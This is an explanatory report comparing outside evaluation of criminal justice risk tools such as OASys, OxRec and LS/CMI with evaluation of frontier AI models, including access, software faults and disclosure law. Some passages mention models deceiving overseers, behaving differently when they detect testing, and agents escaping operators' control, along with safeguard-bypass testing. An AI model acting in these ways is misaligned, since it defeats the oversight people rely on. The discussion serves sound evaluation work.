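# Independent evaluation of criminal justice algorithms and frontier AI: which access and disclosure rules carry over

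## What justice risk tools and frontier models are, and who evaluates them

In an external evaluation of an algorithm, a person or organisation other than its maker or user tests claims about it. In criminal justice, the algorithm is often a risk assessment tool, meaning a questionnaire, formula or program that estimates how likely a person is to reoffend or cause harm. Police forces, courts, prisons and probation services have used such tools for decades, and inspectors, academics and journalists have tried to check them, with mixed success. Outsiders now also ask developers to let them test frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In both fields, outside evaluators seldom control the system, so what they learn depends heavily on what its owner lets them see.

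### How a risk tool works

Until the 1970s, probation officers assessed people by unaided judgement. Statistical scales then came into use, and HM Inspectorate of Probation, which inspects the service in England and Wales, finds that structured tools predict reoffending better than unstructured judgement. Statisticians call the scales actuarial because, as in insurance, they weight facts about a person using records of what earlier people to whom the same facts applied went on to do.

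*A compendium of research and analysis on the Offender Assessment System (OASys)* (Moore, 2015) sets out a 100-point scale of this kind as a proposed revision to the predictor that probation staff then used. The scale estimates the chance of any proven reoffending within two years. Up to 50 points come from fixed facts such as age, sex and criminal record, and up to 35 from circumstances that can change. The other 15 depend on how recently the person was sentenced or released, and fall to zero over about three years without a new offence.

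Take an invented man with 24 points for his age and record. He has just started a community sentence (15 points), has no job (2), uses heroin (5) every day (2) and is markedly impulsive (2). His total is 50. The software then puts the total through a logistic function, a curve that turns any score into a probability:

z = −4.1376 + 0.0744 × score

probability = e^z / (1 + e^z)

At 50 points, z is about −0.42 and the probability is 40%. If he goes two years without a proven offence and nothing else about him changes, his recency points fall from 15 to 4, which lowers the total to 39 and the probability to 23%.

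A validation study can check whether the 40% figure is right by comparing a tool's predictions with what later happened. Moore reports one that tested a scale on 36,221 people, a third of whom reoffended within two years. Given one reoffender and one non-reoffender at random, the scale rated the reoffender as higher risk 77.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. But a tool that ranks people fairly well can still understate the risk of a whole group. Among people given short prison sentences, 56.4% reoffended, almost six percentage points more than the scale predicted.

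Staff often see a risk band instead of a percentage. The same compendium describes a scale for contact sexual reoffending on which 18 or more points out of 32 means "very high" risk. The expected rate of proven reoffending of this kind in that band is 4.57% over two years. The average rate was 1.44%, and the researchers had decided in advance to set the cut-offs at roughly half the average, the average and twice the average. "Very high" therefore means high compared with other people who have a record of sexual offending.

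### The main UK tools, and what the public knows about them

Zilka, Sargeant and Weller (2022), in *Transparency, Governance and Regulation of Algorithmic Tools*, surveyed the tools used across the UK criminal justice system and identified the decision each one informs. They drew on government websites, published reports, journal and news articles, freedom of information replies and conversations with police officers. The table is based mainly on their survey. They warned that some of the tools may no longer be in use.

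| Decision | Tool | What it produces | Who built it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policing | Corvus IOM Case (West Yorkshire Police) | Likelihood of reoffending: low, medium or high | Bought from Bluestar, a UK company |
| Policing | Models in Qlik Sense (Avon and Somerset Police) | A 0–100 score for reoffending and its likely harm; a separate score for becoming a victim | Bespoke models on a bought analytics platform |
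| Charging | HART (Durham Constabulary) | A risk level; people at medium risk could take a programme instead of facing prosecution | The force, with the University of Cambridge |
| Sentencing | OGRS and RSR, in pre-sentence reports | Chance of any proven reoffending, and of seriously harmful reoffending | In-house, Ministry of Justice |
| Prison | Digital Categorisation Service | A suggested security category, which staff can change | The survey names no outside supplier |
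| Prison and probation | OASys, the Offender Assessment System | Reoffending scores, a risk-of-harm rating and a profile of needs | In-house, central government |

The Crown Prosecution Service, which decides on charges in more serious cases, used no algorithmic aid for those decisions and had published no plan to predict risk. OASys uses formulas to produce reoffending scores, but practitioners use their own judgement to rate the risk of serious harm. An evaluator has to know which of the two they are testing.

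Much of the information needed to test these tools was missing. Zilka, Sargeant and Weller knew of no complete list of tools. Avon and Somerset Police's stated aim was better decisions. The force monitored whether its staff liked the software, but it was unclear whether or how it otherwise measured success. The researchers also could not establish what quality controls, if any, applied to the intelligence reports that feed the prison categorisation tool. Forces had tried out many products and dropped them, usually without publishing the results, as Kent Police and the Metropolitan Police did with PredPol, an American program that predicts where crime will happen. The Metropolitan Police complained that vendors withheld information, citing commercial confidentiality. The officers who use a tool, local managers and volunteer ethics committees shared responsibility for checking it, but the survey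 concluded that often none of them had the data, skill and time to do so.

Since then PROBabLE Futures, a research project led by Northumbria University, has built a public map of tools in England and Wales. *Mapping the Probabilistic AI Ecosystem in Criminal Justice in England and Wales* (Taka, Sevegnani and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team divided the system into eight stages, from community policing to probation, searched public sources and interviewed 16 people. Some of those they approached refused or did not reply, so many forces are absent. Northumbria University's *AI in policing* (2026) reports that by June 2026 the map held 70 tools, of which 27 were live and about 34 were at trial or pilot stage. Commercial vendors supplied 52% of the tools. Statewatch's *England and Wales* counted only 27 in trials and classed more than a dozen others as experiments or uses of unknown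 status. The counts seem to differ because the two sources classify unfinished cases differently.

The map improves on the 2022 survey by recording who uses each tool, who made it and how far its deployment has gone. It also includes newer products, with 40% of the tools using generative AI, which produces new text or images, for at least one task. But the fields that Taka and colleagues list for each entry do not include accuracy or test results. The Nuffield Foundation, in *AI and justice* (2026), judged that the justice system is deploying AI faster than independent evidence of its effects is accumulating, and a fuller list of tools does not supply that evidence. The government plans a national register of police AI tools, though Statewatch reports that the register will probably follow the exemptions in freedom of information law.

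Taka and colleagues also restricted the map to tools that use machine learning, so it is unclear whether OASys belongs on it. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *United Kingdom* page reports 9,420 OASys assessments in one week of January 2025 and describes the tool as now incorporating AI techniques. *Artificial Intelligence in Probation* (McClory-Tiarks, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the probation inspectorate, classes it as an actuarial framework without AI. The paper's description fits the published scoring rules better, since anyone with a calculator could apply them. The label matters because a disclosure rule written for "AI" might not cover the tool that affects the most people.

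Some names and systems have also changed since 2022. The Offender Group Reconviction Scale (OGRS) is now the All Reoffending Predictor (ARP). A new system, Assessing Risks, Needs and Strengths (ARNS), was due to replace OASys during 2026. In October 2025, Jake Richards, answering for the Ministry of Justice, said that practitioners in four probation regions were testing ARNS and that elements of it would roll out nationally from March 2026 (Parallel Parliament, *Administration of Justice*, 2025). The UK government's *Prisons and probation* progress page, as it stood on 1 December 2026, lists the national launch of one component, the Sentence Plan, in April, but gives no date for retiring OASys. The replacement looks partial so far, so an evaluator should assume that OASys scores still inform decisions.

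### Frontier models and kinds of access

A frontier model is a very large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. Training on text, images and computer code sets these weights. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples. A single model can draft a letter, write software, look for security flaws in other people's software, or work for hours as an agent that takes actions on a computer. No engineer wrote rules for each of these tasks, so there is no scoring table to consult.

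Evaluators distinguish two levels of access to these systems. With black-box access, they can only submit inputs and see outputs. With white-box access, they can also examine a justice tool's source code or formula, or a frontier model's weights and internal activations, which are the numbers it computes while producing an answer.

Evaluators can learn much more from white-box access to a justice risk tool than to a frontier model. The first version of OGRS was simple enough for The Independent to print in a paragraph, in *Home Office's calculated crime just doesn't add up*. The formula starts from 31, subtracts the person's age and number of youth custody sentences, adds a term for the rate of past convictions, and then adjusts for the current offence. A reader who has that paragraph and the list of offence values knows the intended formula completely. The running software may still depart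 from it, as in a Dutch probation tool where formulas had been swapped, so evaluators may also want the code. Nobody can tell what a frontier model will do just by reading its weights. Researchers can probe the activations for signs of particular behaviour, but the methods are young and need skilled staff and a lot of computing power. Some evaluators therefore also seek embedded assessments, in which they get employee-like access to a developer's staff and documents.

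### Who the evaluators are

Criminal justice has inspectorates with a standing remit. HM Inspectorate of Probation examined over 3,000 cases in its 2018–19 round, looking at how well staff assessed people. Such a review tests how a tool is used more than its formula. Audit offices such as the National Audit Office examine whether public bodies spend money well, and can examine algorithms as part of that work. Measurement laboratories such as the UK's National Physical Laboratory test equipment under controlled conditions. Academics, campaign groups and journalists work from published data and freedom of information requests, most famously in journalists' work on COMPAS, a commercial American tool.

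Most of the detailed statistics on OGRS and OASys come from the Ministry of Justice, which designed the predictors and has itself checked them against later reoffending. Its studies are public and often report weaknesses openly, but they are not independent evaluations.

Frontier AI has fewer and newer evaluators. METR, a non-profit research group in California, measures the length and difficulty of tasks that AI agents can complete on their own, and reviews developers' safety claims. Apollo Research, based in London, specialises in testing models for deception, such as hiding their actions from the people overseeing them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards. Academics and journalists also test frontier models, usually with the same access as any paying customer.

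### Where the two fields differ

A justice tool usually makes one prediction, which can later be checked against what happened. Government researchers checked the fourth version of OGRS against about 604,000 cases with known two-year outcomes. In the tenth of cases with the highest scores, the tool predicted that 64.2% would reoffend, and 65.7% did. Such checks are possible but imperfect, because proven reoffending covers only what the authorities find out about. Zilka, Sargeant and Weller also note that an unreliable predictive policing program in one area could change who gets arrested there, and so distort the scores that courts see later.

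Rare harms weaken that comparison even in criminal justice. On the scale for contact sexual reoffending, the bands rank a reoffender above a non-reoffender only about 68% of the time, and the plausible range for the "very high" band runs from 3.5% to 5.9%. The gravest risks from frontier models, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or agents permanently escaping their operators' control, are rarer still or have not yet occurred. Without a record of past cases, evaluators test whether the model can do the dangerous task at all, or whether it will misbehave when a simulation gives it a reason to. They then need a further argument to get from the test result to the risk in the world. Unlike a scoring formula, a model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, a problem known as evaluation awareness.

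Justice risk tools and frontier models also differ in how quickly they are replaced. The general reoffending predictor that OASys adopted in August 2009 was based on assessments from 2002 to 2004, and in 2015 Moore was still proposing its successor. Frontier AI developers replace their leading models within months, so a slow evaluation may describe a model that is no longer sold.

Criminal justice tools also differ from frontier models in that a deploying body, the police force or probation service that uses the tool on people, normally comes between the supplier and the evaluator. The deploying body negotiates the contract, holds records of outcomes and answers freedom of information requests, so an evaluator whom the supplier turns away can still go to it. It also has duties that it cannot hand to the supplier. In the 2020 Bridges case, on facial recognition in South Wales, the Court of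 Appeal said that a force must satisfy itself, directly or through independent verification, that its software has no unacceptable bias by race or sex.

A frontier developer often builds the model, uses it inside the company and sells access to it, so an evaluator may have no one to ask for access except the company whose product is being tested. When a public body is the customer, it is an intermediary the evaluator can approach. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues report that the Probation Service has piloted Microsoft's Copilot and OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise, which makes it a deploying body like any other. Its public duties cover how it uses these products, but how far they extend to the underlying models probably depends on what its contracts let it demand.

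## Deciding which claim to test

People who say that a risk tool works may mean any of four things: that the software computes what its designers intended, that its predictions are accurate, that its errors fall evenly across groups, or that staff make better decisions when they use it. Some of these claims can be true of a tool while others are false. Each requires different evidence, so an external evaluator should decide which claim to test before asking for access.

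Checking the computation usually takes the least work. The evaluator needs the intended formula and a way to run the live software or read its code. They can then work out what a few invented people should score and check whether the software gives the same scores. This requires no data on reoffending, and a mismatch is close to proof of a fault. Testing accuracy requires a validation study, which needs either old records or a wait of a year or two to see who reoffends. To test whether errors fall evenly across groups, the evaluator must also know each person's group and decide which kind of error matters most.

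The claim that a tool improves decisions is the hardest to establish, because the evaluator has to compare what staff did with what they would have done without it. One way to do this is to introduce the tool in some offices before others. Even an accurate tool may not change decisions if staff ignore it or would have reached the same view anyway.

### OxRec: a validated formula in faulty software

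In 2025 the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) examined the risk tools used by the country's probation service. Its report, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, published in February 2026, found that the tools had opposite weaknesses. Three of them were for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences, and the inspectors found no faults in the software that calculated the scores. But the service had no evidence that anyone had validated two of these tools on a Dutch population, and the Dutch study of the third used data from 1995 to 2002, so nobody knew how accurate the predictions were.

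University of Oxford researchers built OxRec, the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool, in 2016 from the records of 37,100 Swedish prisoners. It uses facts such as age, sex, drug use and income to estimate the chance that a person will reoffend within one or two years. Before the Dutch probation service adopted it in 2018, the developers tested it on 15,401 people in the Netherlands. It ranked a reoffender above a non-reoffender 68% of the time, compared with 75% in Sweden. It also greatly overestimated the overall risk, so the developers scaled everyone's prediction down by the same factor.

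That study had weak spots. For example, volunteering and looking after children counted as work in the Dutch version, while the Swedish data counted only paid work. Eleven of the thirteen facts differed from the original in some such way. But it was at least a test of the formula. Nobody had tested the software properly until the inspectors, as the service's supervisors, read the source code, the design documents and the version history. They found three faults, all present since 2018:

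- The software used the formula for prisoners on people who were not in prison, and the other way round. This overstated the risk for non-prisoners and understated it for prisoners.
- It classed people who had spent less than six months in prison as non-prisoners. For them the two faults cancelled out, because the "non-prisoner" label sent them to the prisoner formula. Correcting the swap alone would have given this group the wrong formula.
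- It gave drug misuse a weight of 0.512 in the prediction of general reoffending, where the published figure is 0.571. This understated the risk for drug users.

To estimate the combined effect, the inspectors generated every possible combination of answers, just over 2.9 million. They calculated the risk for each twice, once as the developers intended and once as the probation software did.

| | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
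|---|---|---|
| Correct risk band | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Band too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Band too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| Average underestimate | 4.9 points | 1 point |
| Average overestimate | 6.2 points | 0.8 points |

The predicted percentage was always at least slightly wrong, but the bands are wide enough that many of the errors did not change a person's band. "Medium" risk of general reoffending runs from 30% to 50%, so a person who scores 35% instead of 37% stays in the same band. The errors were smaller for violence because the formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners differ less for violence than for general reoffending.

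The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's press release, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), reports the 21% as "approximately a quarter of the recommendations". This goes further than the evidence, because the inspectors did not recalculate any real assessments. Their simulation counts every combination once, so half of the simulated people are women, who make up a much smaller share of people on probation. The share of real people in the wrong band could be higher or lower than 21%.

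The 21% also includes error that did not come from programming faults. The original formula had two factors that the Dutch version lacked, migration background and severe mental illness, and the simulation treats their absence as an error. The Dutch version left out migration background to avoid discriminating, and instead gave everyone 30.75% of its weight, the share of the Swedish prisoners who had such a background. It had no data on severe mental illness, so it treated everyone as having none. That understates the risk for people with psychosis, and the inspectors were right to object. But repairing the code would not have removed the error caused by these two omissions, and the inspectors did not report how large it was.

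The evidence on discrimination concerns two factors OxRec uses, a neighbourhood score and a person's income. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights classes both as likely stand-ins for race or nationality. Under its guidance, public bodies may use such factors only on strict conditions, including that they substantially improve the predictions and that no reasonable alternative exists. When Gijs van Dijck, a professor, criticised the neighbourhood score in 2020, the service replied that the score shifted the predicted chance by only 0–2% on average. The inspectors reasoned that a factor with so little effect probably does not improve the predictions much. The service had not justified either factor. But nobody had compared OxRec's errors for people with and without a migration background, so it remains unknown how much they differ between the two groups.

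It is also unclear how far OxRec affected decisions. The service used it about 43,500 times a year, and officers' final ratings matched its output in 78% of cases, but nobody can tell how often they would have reached the same rating without it. The score may have influenced them, because the software showed it just before asking for their own rating, and a training podcast told them their judgement alone was as reliable as tossing a coin. The inspectors did not study whether wrong scores led to wrong advice.

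The inspectorate reported its first findings to the service and the ministry in mid-2025. The service corrected the swapped formulas that autumn but kept using OxRec until 12 February 2026, the day the report came out. Van Bruggen, the responsible minister, told parliament that the service had needed time to prepare new working arrangements (*Antwoorden Kamervragen over het gebruik van foutieve algoritmes bij de reclassering*, 2026). During the pause, officers were to rely on their own structured judgement, with safeguards such as review by a colleague. The service also promised to check all the software before using OxRec again, according to the government's formal response, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026). Ministers expected to update parliament in autumn 2026.

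In the same response, the ministry argued that nobody can now establish whether the faults changed any advice, because the advice always rested on human judgement. That seems right, but if the service has kept the answers officers entered, it could still recalculate the scores and count how many people it placed in the wrong band. This would replace the simulated 21% with a real figure and identify the cases most worth reviewing.

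### LS/CMI: the right number with the wrong label

Scotland's error was of a different type, and a user found it. Social workers and prison staff there have used the Level of Service/Case Management Inventory (LS/CMI) to assess people with a history of offending, on paper since 2006 and on computer since 2010. The computer system turns their answers into a score and displays a risk level, from very low to very high. In some cases the level stayed at its first value after staff entered new information that changed the score. A person first rated low risk could therefore rise to a high score and still appear as low risk. The justice secretary, Keith Brown, explained the fault in a letter printed in *Risk management in the justice system* (2022), from the Scottish Parliament's Criminal Justice Committee.

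Brown (2022), in *Justice system approach to risk assessment*, told parliament that the risk score and the risk level disagreed in 1,317 of 103,394 assessments, or about 1.3%. Of these, 285 were in open cases and 1,032 in closed ones. *Eight life prisoners temporarily released 'had wrong risk score'* (STV News, 2022) gives the 1,317 as a share of 24,000, which would be more than 5%, but 24,000 was roughly the number of open cases, and most of the mismatches were in closed ones. In 537 of those closed cases, staff had overridden the displayed level, so the error may have had no effect.

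Eight of the affected people were life prisoners who had received temporary release. The Scottish Government's *Scoring error in the LS/CMI system* (2022) reports that officials reviewed their cases and all 285 open ones, and found no public protection issues. This finding is reassuring about immediate danger, but it does not establish whether a correct level would have led to a different decision. Officials left that question to a longer review by the Risk Management Authority, a public body that supports users of the tool.

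A prison service user reported the mismatch to the IT contractor's helpdesk on 13 January 2022. The government learned of it on 24 January, according to the Scottish Government's *SPS correspondence* (2022), and in late February investigators realised that the fault affected other users too. Some of the closed cases dated back to 2012, so the fault may have gone unreported for ten years. Alternatively, the merger of 33 separate copies of the system into one, which the government finished in November 2021, may have introduced the fault and altered older records.

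The Scottish Government relied heavily on users to find such faults. When it hired NVT Computing to centralise and support the system, the notice, *LS/CMI System Centralisation and Support* (2021), provided for fixing bugs as users identified them. The tender for the next contract, *Case 487142* (2022), issued two weeks after the helpdesk call, used almost the same words. Its summary of the contractor's duties includes security testing but no routine check that the system scores people correctly. Users are poorly placed to catch scoring errors, because a wrong level that looks plausible gives them no reason to complain.

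The evidence suggests that the fault was in the IT system, not in the LS/CMI instrument (its questions and scoring rules). The system calculated a new number but did not update the label. While investigating, officials found signs of another error, in the scoring of alcohol and drug use, which probably overstated risk. They then told social workers to go back to the paper version of LS/CMI, which would not have fixed the problem if the instrument were at fault.

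An outside firm later reviewed the IT system from end to end and found a number of defects. Officials confirmed this in the Scottish Government's *Disclosure of Leidos Report* (2024), but they withheld the firm's report and have not published the exact cause. Staff were still working on paper in March 2023. Even so, in a notice to possible suppliers, the Scottish Government's *Risk Needs Assessment and Case Management Instrument* (2024), officials still described LS/CMI as the current tool in all 32 local authorities and 15 prisons.

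### Why a validation study would have missed both faults

In a typical validation study, researchers apply the published formula to old records without running the live software. OxRec's developers could have done this perfectly and still learned nothing about the program that Dutch probation officers would use. Similarly, a study of LS/CMI that scored people from the paper manual would not test its software.

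A study that used scores from the live system would have been more likely to catch these errors, but might still have missed them. With OxRec, researchers would probably have noticed that the tool predicted too little reoffending among prisoners and too much among everyone else. But the old Swedish data already offered a good explanation, so they might have adjusted the predictions without finding the swap. With LS/CMI, the stuck levels would not have affected a study of the numerical scores. A study of the levels would have included them, but errors in 1.3% of records would make little difference to a measure of accuracy.

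Simple software tests would have caught both faults, as long as the tester chose the right cases. For OxRec, the tester would only have needed to invent a prisoner and a non-prisoner with otherwise identical answers, calculate both risks by hand and compare them with the software's output. The same approach could have failed with LS/CMI, because the first level it displayed was correct. The tester would have had to save an assessment, change the answers and check whether the level changed too. Test cases therefore need to reflect how staff use a system over months, including corrections and reassessments. Searching the stored records would also have worked. Once officials knew what to look for, they wrote scripts that found the 1,317 mismatches within days.

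Software tests, in turn, miss problems in the formula itself. Even if the Dutch service had programmed OxRec perfectly, the tool would still have relied on weights from Swedish prisoners of the 2000s. An evaluator with little time should probably check the computation first, because the check is quick and an error there undermines any accuracy figure quoted for the formula. But passing this check should not count as evidence that the tool predicts well.

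### The corresponding claims about a frontier model

Frontier models have no published formula and usually make no single prediction to check. Most claims about them that matter for safety instead concern what the model can do, whether its safeguards hold, how it tends to behave, or what the developer does internally.

| Claim | Example | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model cannot break into a well-defended company network by itself | Attempts at the task with good tools, skilled prompting and plenty of computing time |
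| Effectiveness of safeguards | Users cannot get help with making a biological weapon | Sustained attempts by skilled people to get past the refusals and filters |
| The model's tendencies | The model does not deceive the people overseeing it | Simulations that give it a reason to deceive, records of real use, study of its internal activations |
| The developer's internal practice | Staff review what the model does when it works inside the company | Logs, documents, interviews and inspection of the monitoring system |

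An evaluator can easily mistake evidence about one of these claims for evidence about another. If a model refuses to help with a dangerous experiment, the refusal is weak evidence that the safeguards work and almost no evidence about whether the model has the knowledge to help. Testing capability requires a version that does not refuse, while testing the safeguards requires the version that customers get.

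If a model completes the task in a capability test, that also more or less settles whether it can do it. If it fails, the evaluator may have given it poor tools or too little time, so the strength of a claim that the model cannot do the task depends on how hard the evaluator tried to make it succeed.

A model's tendencies are separate from its capabilities, because a model that can deceive may hardly ever do so. The evaluator has to estimate how often it would deceive in situations that resemble real use, which is harder when the model can tell it is being tested. Records of real use avoid much of this problem, but the developer usually holds them.

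Questions about internal practice are the closest to those the Dutch inspectors asked about software testing and oversight. An evaluator cannot learn by prompting a model whether anyone reads the alerts from its monitoring system. Finding out requires access to people and records, so an evaluator with only black-box access should not offer a view on it.

The four claims about risk tools still have rough counterparts for frontier AI. To check whether errors fall evenly, an evaluator can test whether a safeguard works as well in Welsh or Urdu as in English. Implementation errors are just as possible. A developer might describe a filter accurately, test it properly and then fail to switch it on for one of the routes customers use to reach the model. As with OxRec, a good study of the design would not reveal this.

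### Testing the version in use

By 2018, the name OxRec referred to three different things: the original Swedish formula, the rescaled formula that the developers had tested on Dutch data, and the program that probation officers used. The probation service could cite a validation study for the rescaled formula, but officers relied on the program.

Frontier AI products have more parts that can change while the name stays the same. They include the model's weights, the hidden instructions that the developer places before a user's message, the tools the model can use, the filters around it and how much computation it may use for an answer. Changing any of these can alter a test result. When evaluators test a model before release, some of these parts may not be final.

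Evaluators can partly account for differences between the tested and released versions by recording exactly what they tested and asking the developer to list what changed before release. They can then repeat a sample of the tests on the released product, as ordinary customers, and again every few months. If the results shift, either something has changed or the original test was unreliable.

How closely the tested version must match the released one depends on the claim. A capability test may use a version without filters, as long as it has the released model's weights or the evaluator can show that the differences are unimportant. A test of safeguards has to use the same filters, instructions and settings that customers get.

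### Justice services built on general-purpose models

Probation and policing now use services that combine the two kinds of system. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues describe a search function, built on a language model, in the case management system for probation staff in England and Wales. It finds case notes with a similar meaning to the search terms, even if the wording differs or contains misspellings. Justice Transcribe, an in-house tool that transcribes and summarises meetings, handled over 800,000 meetings between October 2025 and June 2026, and officials report that it halved note-taking time.

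Neither these tools nor the Copilot and ChatGPT pilots calculate a risk score, but their output can affect one. If a search misses a note about a threat to a former partner, the officer may rate the person's risk too low, and nothing in the risk tool will look wrong. The supplier's general test results for the model would not show how often searches miss relevant notes in real probation records, which are full of abbreviations and local shorthand. An evaluator could measure this by asking experienced officers to mark the relevant notes in a sample of cases and counting how many the search returns.

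The four claims about risk tools also fit Justice Transcribe fairly well. An evaluator would want to know whether each summary is saved in full to the right person's file, whether it reflects what people said, whether it is worse for some accents or for people with a speech impairment, and whether officers make better decisions with it. The tool halved note-taking time, but that doesn't settle any of these questions. The expected benefit of saving time is also uncertain. The government-commissioned Independent Sentencing Review hoped that officers would use the time to build relationships with the people they supervise, but McClory-Tiarks and colleagues point out that taking notes by hand may be part of how officers build those relationships. Staff may also have to spend some of the time checking the output.

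Hertfordshire Constabulary tried using language models to draft witness statements. This saved time for the officers taking the statements, but it made more work for disclosure officers and the Crown Prosecution Service, who had to disclose every version of each one. Evaluators who measured only the quality of the drafts, or only the time saved in taking statements, could have judged the trial a success. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues cite the trial to urge caution about a recommendation in the Leveson Review of the criminal courts that each justice agency should develop or buy its own AI tools.

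West Midlands Police had a more public failure when its intelligence on supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv included a match against West Ham that never took place. The force used that intelligence to advise on the decision to bar the supporters from a match at Aston Villa in November 2025. In January 2026 its chief constable, Craig Guildford, told MPs that the error had come from Microsoft Copilot, having earlier told them that it came from a Google search.

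Testing the underlying model could have shown roughly how often it invents events, and whether it does so less when it can search the web. It could not have shown that an invented match would get through the force's own checks, or that senior officers would not know which tool had produced it. Testing the service might have shown both. For example, an evaluator could plant a few false statements in the material for a training exercise, then count how many reach the final document and how many the staff can trace to their source.

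But a test of the service can go out of date as soon as the supplier changes the model. A newer model might make fewer but more believable mistakes, which staff who have come to trust it are less likely to catch. A police force that buys such a service therefore needs someone to test the model whenever it changes, and to test how its staff use it. The supplier can do much of the model testing once for all its customers, but only the force can give an evaluator access to its staff and documents.

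## Establishing a right to information

A police force can give an evaluator access to its staff and documents, and a supplier can give access to its software, but either may refuse. The evaluator's options then depend largely on who they are. Members of the public can demand documents that a public body already holds. Auditors and inspectors with statutory powers can examine internal records and systems, and buyers can demand whatever their contracts provide for. In frontier AI, an evaluator appointed by neither a government nor the developer appears to have no legal right of access.

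| Route in criminal justice | Who can use it | What it reaches | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom of information request (UK) | Anyone | Recorded information that a public body holds | Exemptions, a cost limit, and anything that only the supplier holds |
| Public register | Anyone | Whatever the public body put in the entry | No right to the evidence behind the entry |
| Statutory audit or inspection | The audit office, inspectorate or regulator that the law names | Internal records, systems and staff | The limits of its remit and skills, and records that nobody kept |
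| Idaho's 2019 act | Anyone, for documents on how a tool was built and tested; parties to a case, for the defendant's score | Pretrial tools, including a private builder's documents | Tools for sentencing, prison and probation |
| Purchase contract | The buyer, and anyone else the contract names | Whatever the supplier agreed to provide | The buyer's bargaining power |

### Freedom of information requests

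Under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, anyone can ask a police force or government department for recorded information without giving a reason. The public body normally has 20 working days to reply. The Act doesn't apply to private suppliers, but it covers information they hold on a public body's behalf. Scotland has its own, similar law.

In evidence to a parliamentary inquiry on AI and human rights, the Prison Reform Trust (2025), a penal reform charity, drew on an equality analysis released under freedom of information law. The analysis covered the prison service's security categorisation policy, including the digital tool that suggests a category for each prisoner. Muslim and ethnic minority men are over-represented in prison, and even more so in the higher security categories. The analysis found that this disparity grew slightly when the service piloted the tool, that the tool did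 not appear to be the cause, and that it did not reduce the disparity either. The charity wanted to know whether the disparity came from the intelligence reports the tool uses. The analysis did not show this, and a public body does not have to do new research to answer a freedom of information request.

Suppliers' secrets usually come under section 43 of the Act, the commercial exemption, which lets a public body withhold trade secrets and other information whose release would be likely to harm someone's commercial interests. The body can refuse a request on this ground only if the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in release, so a supplier's objection is not enough on its own. A requester who disagrees with the decision can complain to the information regulator and then appeal to a tribunal.

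Other exemptions cover information received in confidence and information whose release would hinder law enforcement. A police force can also refuse a request if finding the material would take more than 18 hours of staff time. For a central government department, the limit is 24 hours. An evaluator who asks for "everything about" a tool may well exceed that limit, so it is better to ask by name for the contract, the validation study, the equality assessment, the acceptance test results and the list of software changes. A reply that the force holds no bias test of its facial recognition software can be more useful than a heavily redacted report.

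### Public registers

Evaluators can use registers to find out which tools exist. Under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), UK government departments must publish a record in a standard format for any tool that significantly influences decisions about the public or interacts with the public directly. This requirement is government policy, not statute, and it does not bind police forces.

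An ATRS record can describe a test without giving its results. The Violence in Prisons Estimator predicts how many violent incidents a prisoner will be involved in over the next year, and it is used in about 50,000 first decisions on prisoners' security categories and 83,000 later reviews each year. Its record refers to "a thorough model bias evaluation" but, as the Prison Reform Trust points out, omits the analysis and results, so readers cannot check the claim. An evaluator can still learn from the record that the bias evaluation exists and request it by name.

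The Netherlands has a government-wide national algorithm register. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid reported that by the end of 2025 the register included the high-risk AI systems and other high-impact algorithms in use across the ministry. Disclosing that an algorithm is in use does not reveal faults in its software. Dutch inspectors found the probation service transparent about using risk algorithms, including OxRec, but OxRec's formulas had been swapped since 2018.

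### Statutory audit and the iTrechter case

Auditors with statutory powers can check the algorithm behind a register entry. The Dutch Court of Audit's annual report *Rapport bij het Jaarverslag 2025 Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid (VI)* (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2026) examines iTrechter, an algorithm that the Dutch police use to spot suspicious vehicles. Roadside cameras read the number plate of every passing car. The software compares the camera data with profiles of behaviour that the police associate with particular crimes, and reports a "hit" when a vehicle fits one. Officers choose which hits to follow up. A single hit does not entitle them to use their powers, so they must also observe other suspicious behaviour.

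The auditors looked at how one team used iTrechter on motorways and other main routes. They checked 48 risks in four areas: governance, data and model, privacy, and IT management. They concluded that the police controlled most of these risks well or partly. For example, a public prosecutor has to approve each profile before use, and no profile may run for more than a year. The team also often discusses its profiles with the people who build them, so errors get corrected quickly.

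The auditors also found several failings:

- The police had never carried out a data protection impact assessment, which the law requires for processing on this scale.
- For some profiles, they had not adequately explained why they needed the data.
- The application form for a new profile did not ask whether the police were allowed to use the data for that purpose, and the procedure did not address indirect discrimination.
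- The software was out of date and could fail beyond repair. The police had been planning to replace it for five years.
- They could not properly show that all the connected IT systems were secure.

An information request might have revealed that the impact assessment did not exist. It would probably not have produced the reasons for individual profiles, because those show what the police look for, but the auditors could read those reasons and judge whether they were good enough.

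But even the auditors could not find out how well iTrechter works. For this team's profiles, the police did not track what happened after a hit, so nobody could tell how many hits officers followed up or how many of those led to anything. Even with a right to inspect police records, an evaluator could not measure the tool's accuracy until the police had started recording outcomes and enough time had passed. The published report also gives mostly ratings of low, medium or high remaining risk, so outsiders have to rely on the auditors' judgement.

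In the UK, the National Audit Office has a legal right to the documents it reasonably needs from the departments it audits. The data protection regulator can order an assessment of a public body, or of a supplier that processes personal data for one. It is one of the few UK bodies that can go directly to the supplier, but its power covers compliance with data protection law, not accuracy in general. Legal powers are also of little use without technical skill. The Prison Reform Trust wants the prison and probation inspectorates equipped to examine algorithms, and worries that current scrutiny of prison risk work focuses more on whether staff completed a process than on how well they did it.

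### Idaho's law on pretrial tools

US states can require disclosure by law, as Idaho did in 2019 for tools that help judges decide whether to release a defendant before trial. The public must be able to inspect, audit and test the documents, data and records that the developer used to build or validate such a tool. If a court has considered a tool's score in a case, the parties can review the calculations and data behind it. Neither the developer nor the user can cite trade secrecy to block disclosure in a criminal case.

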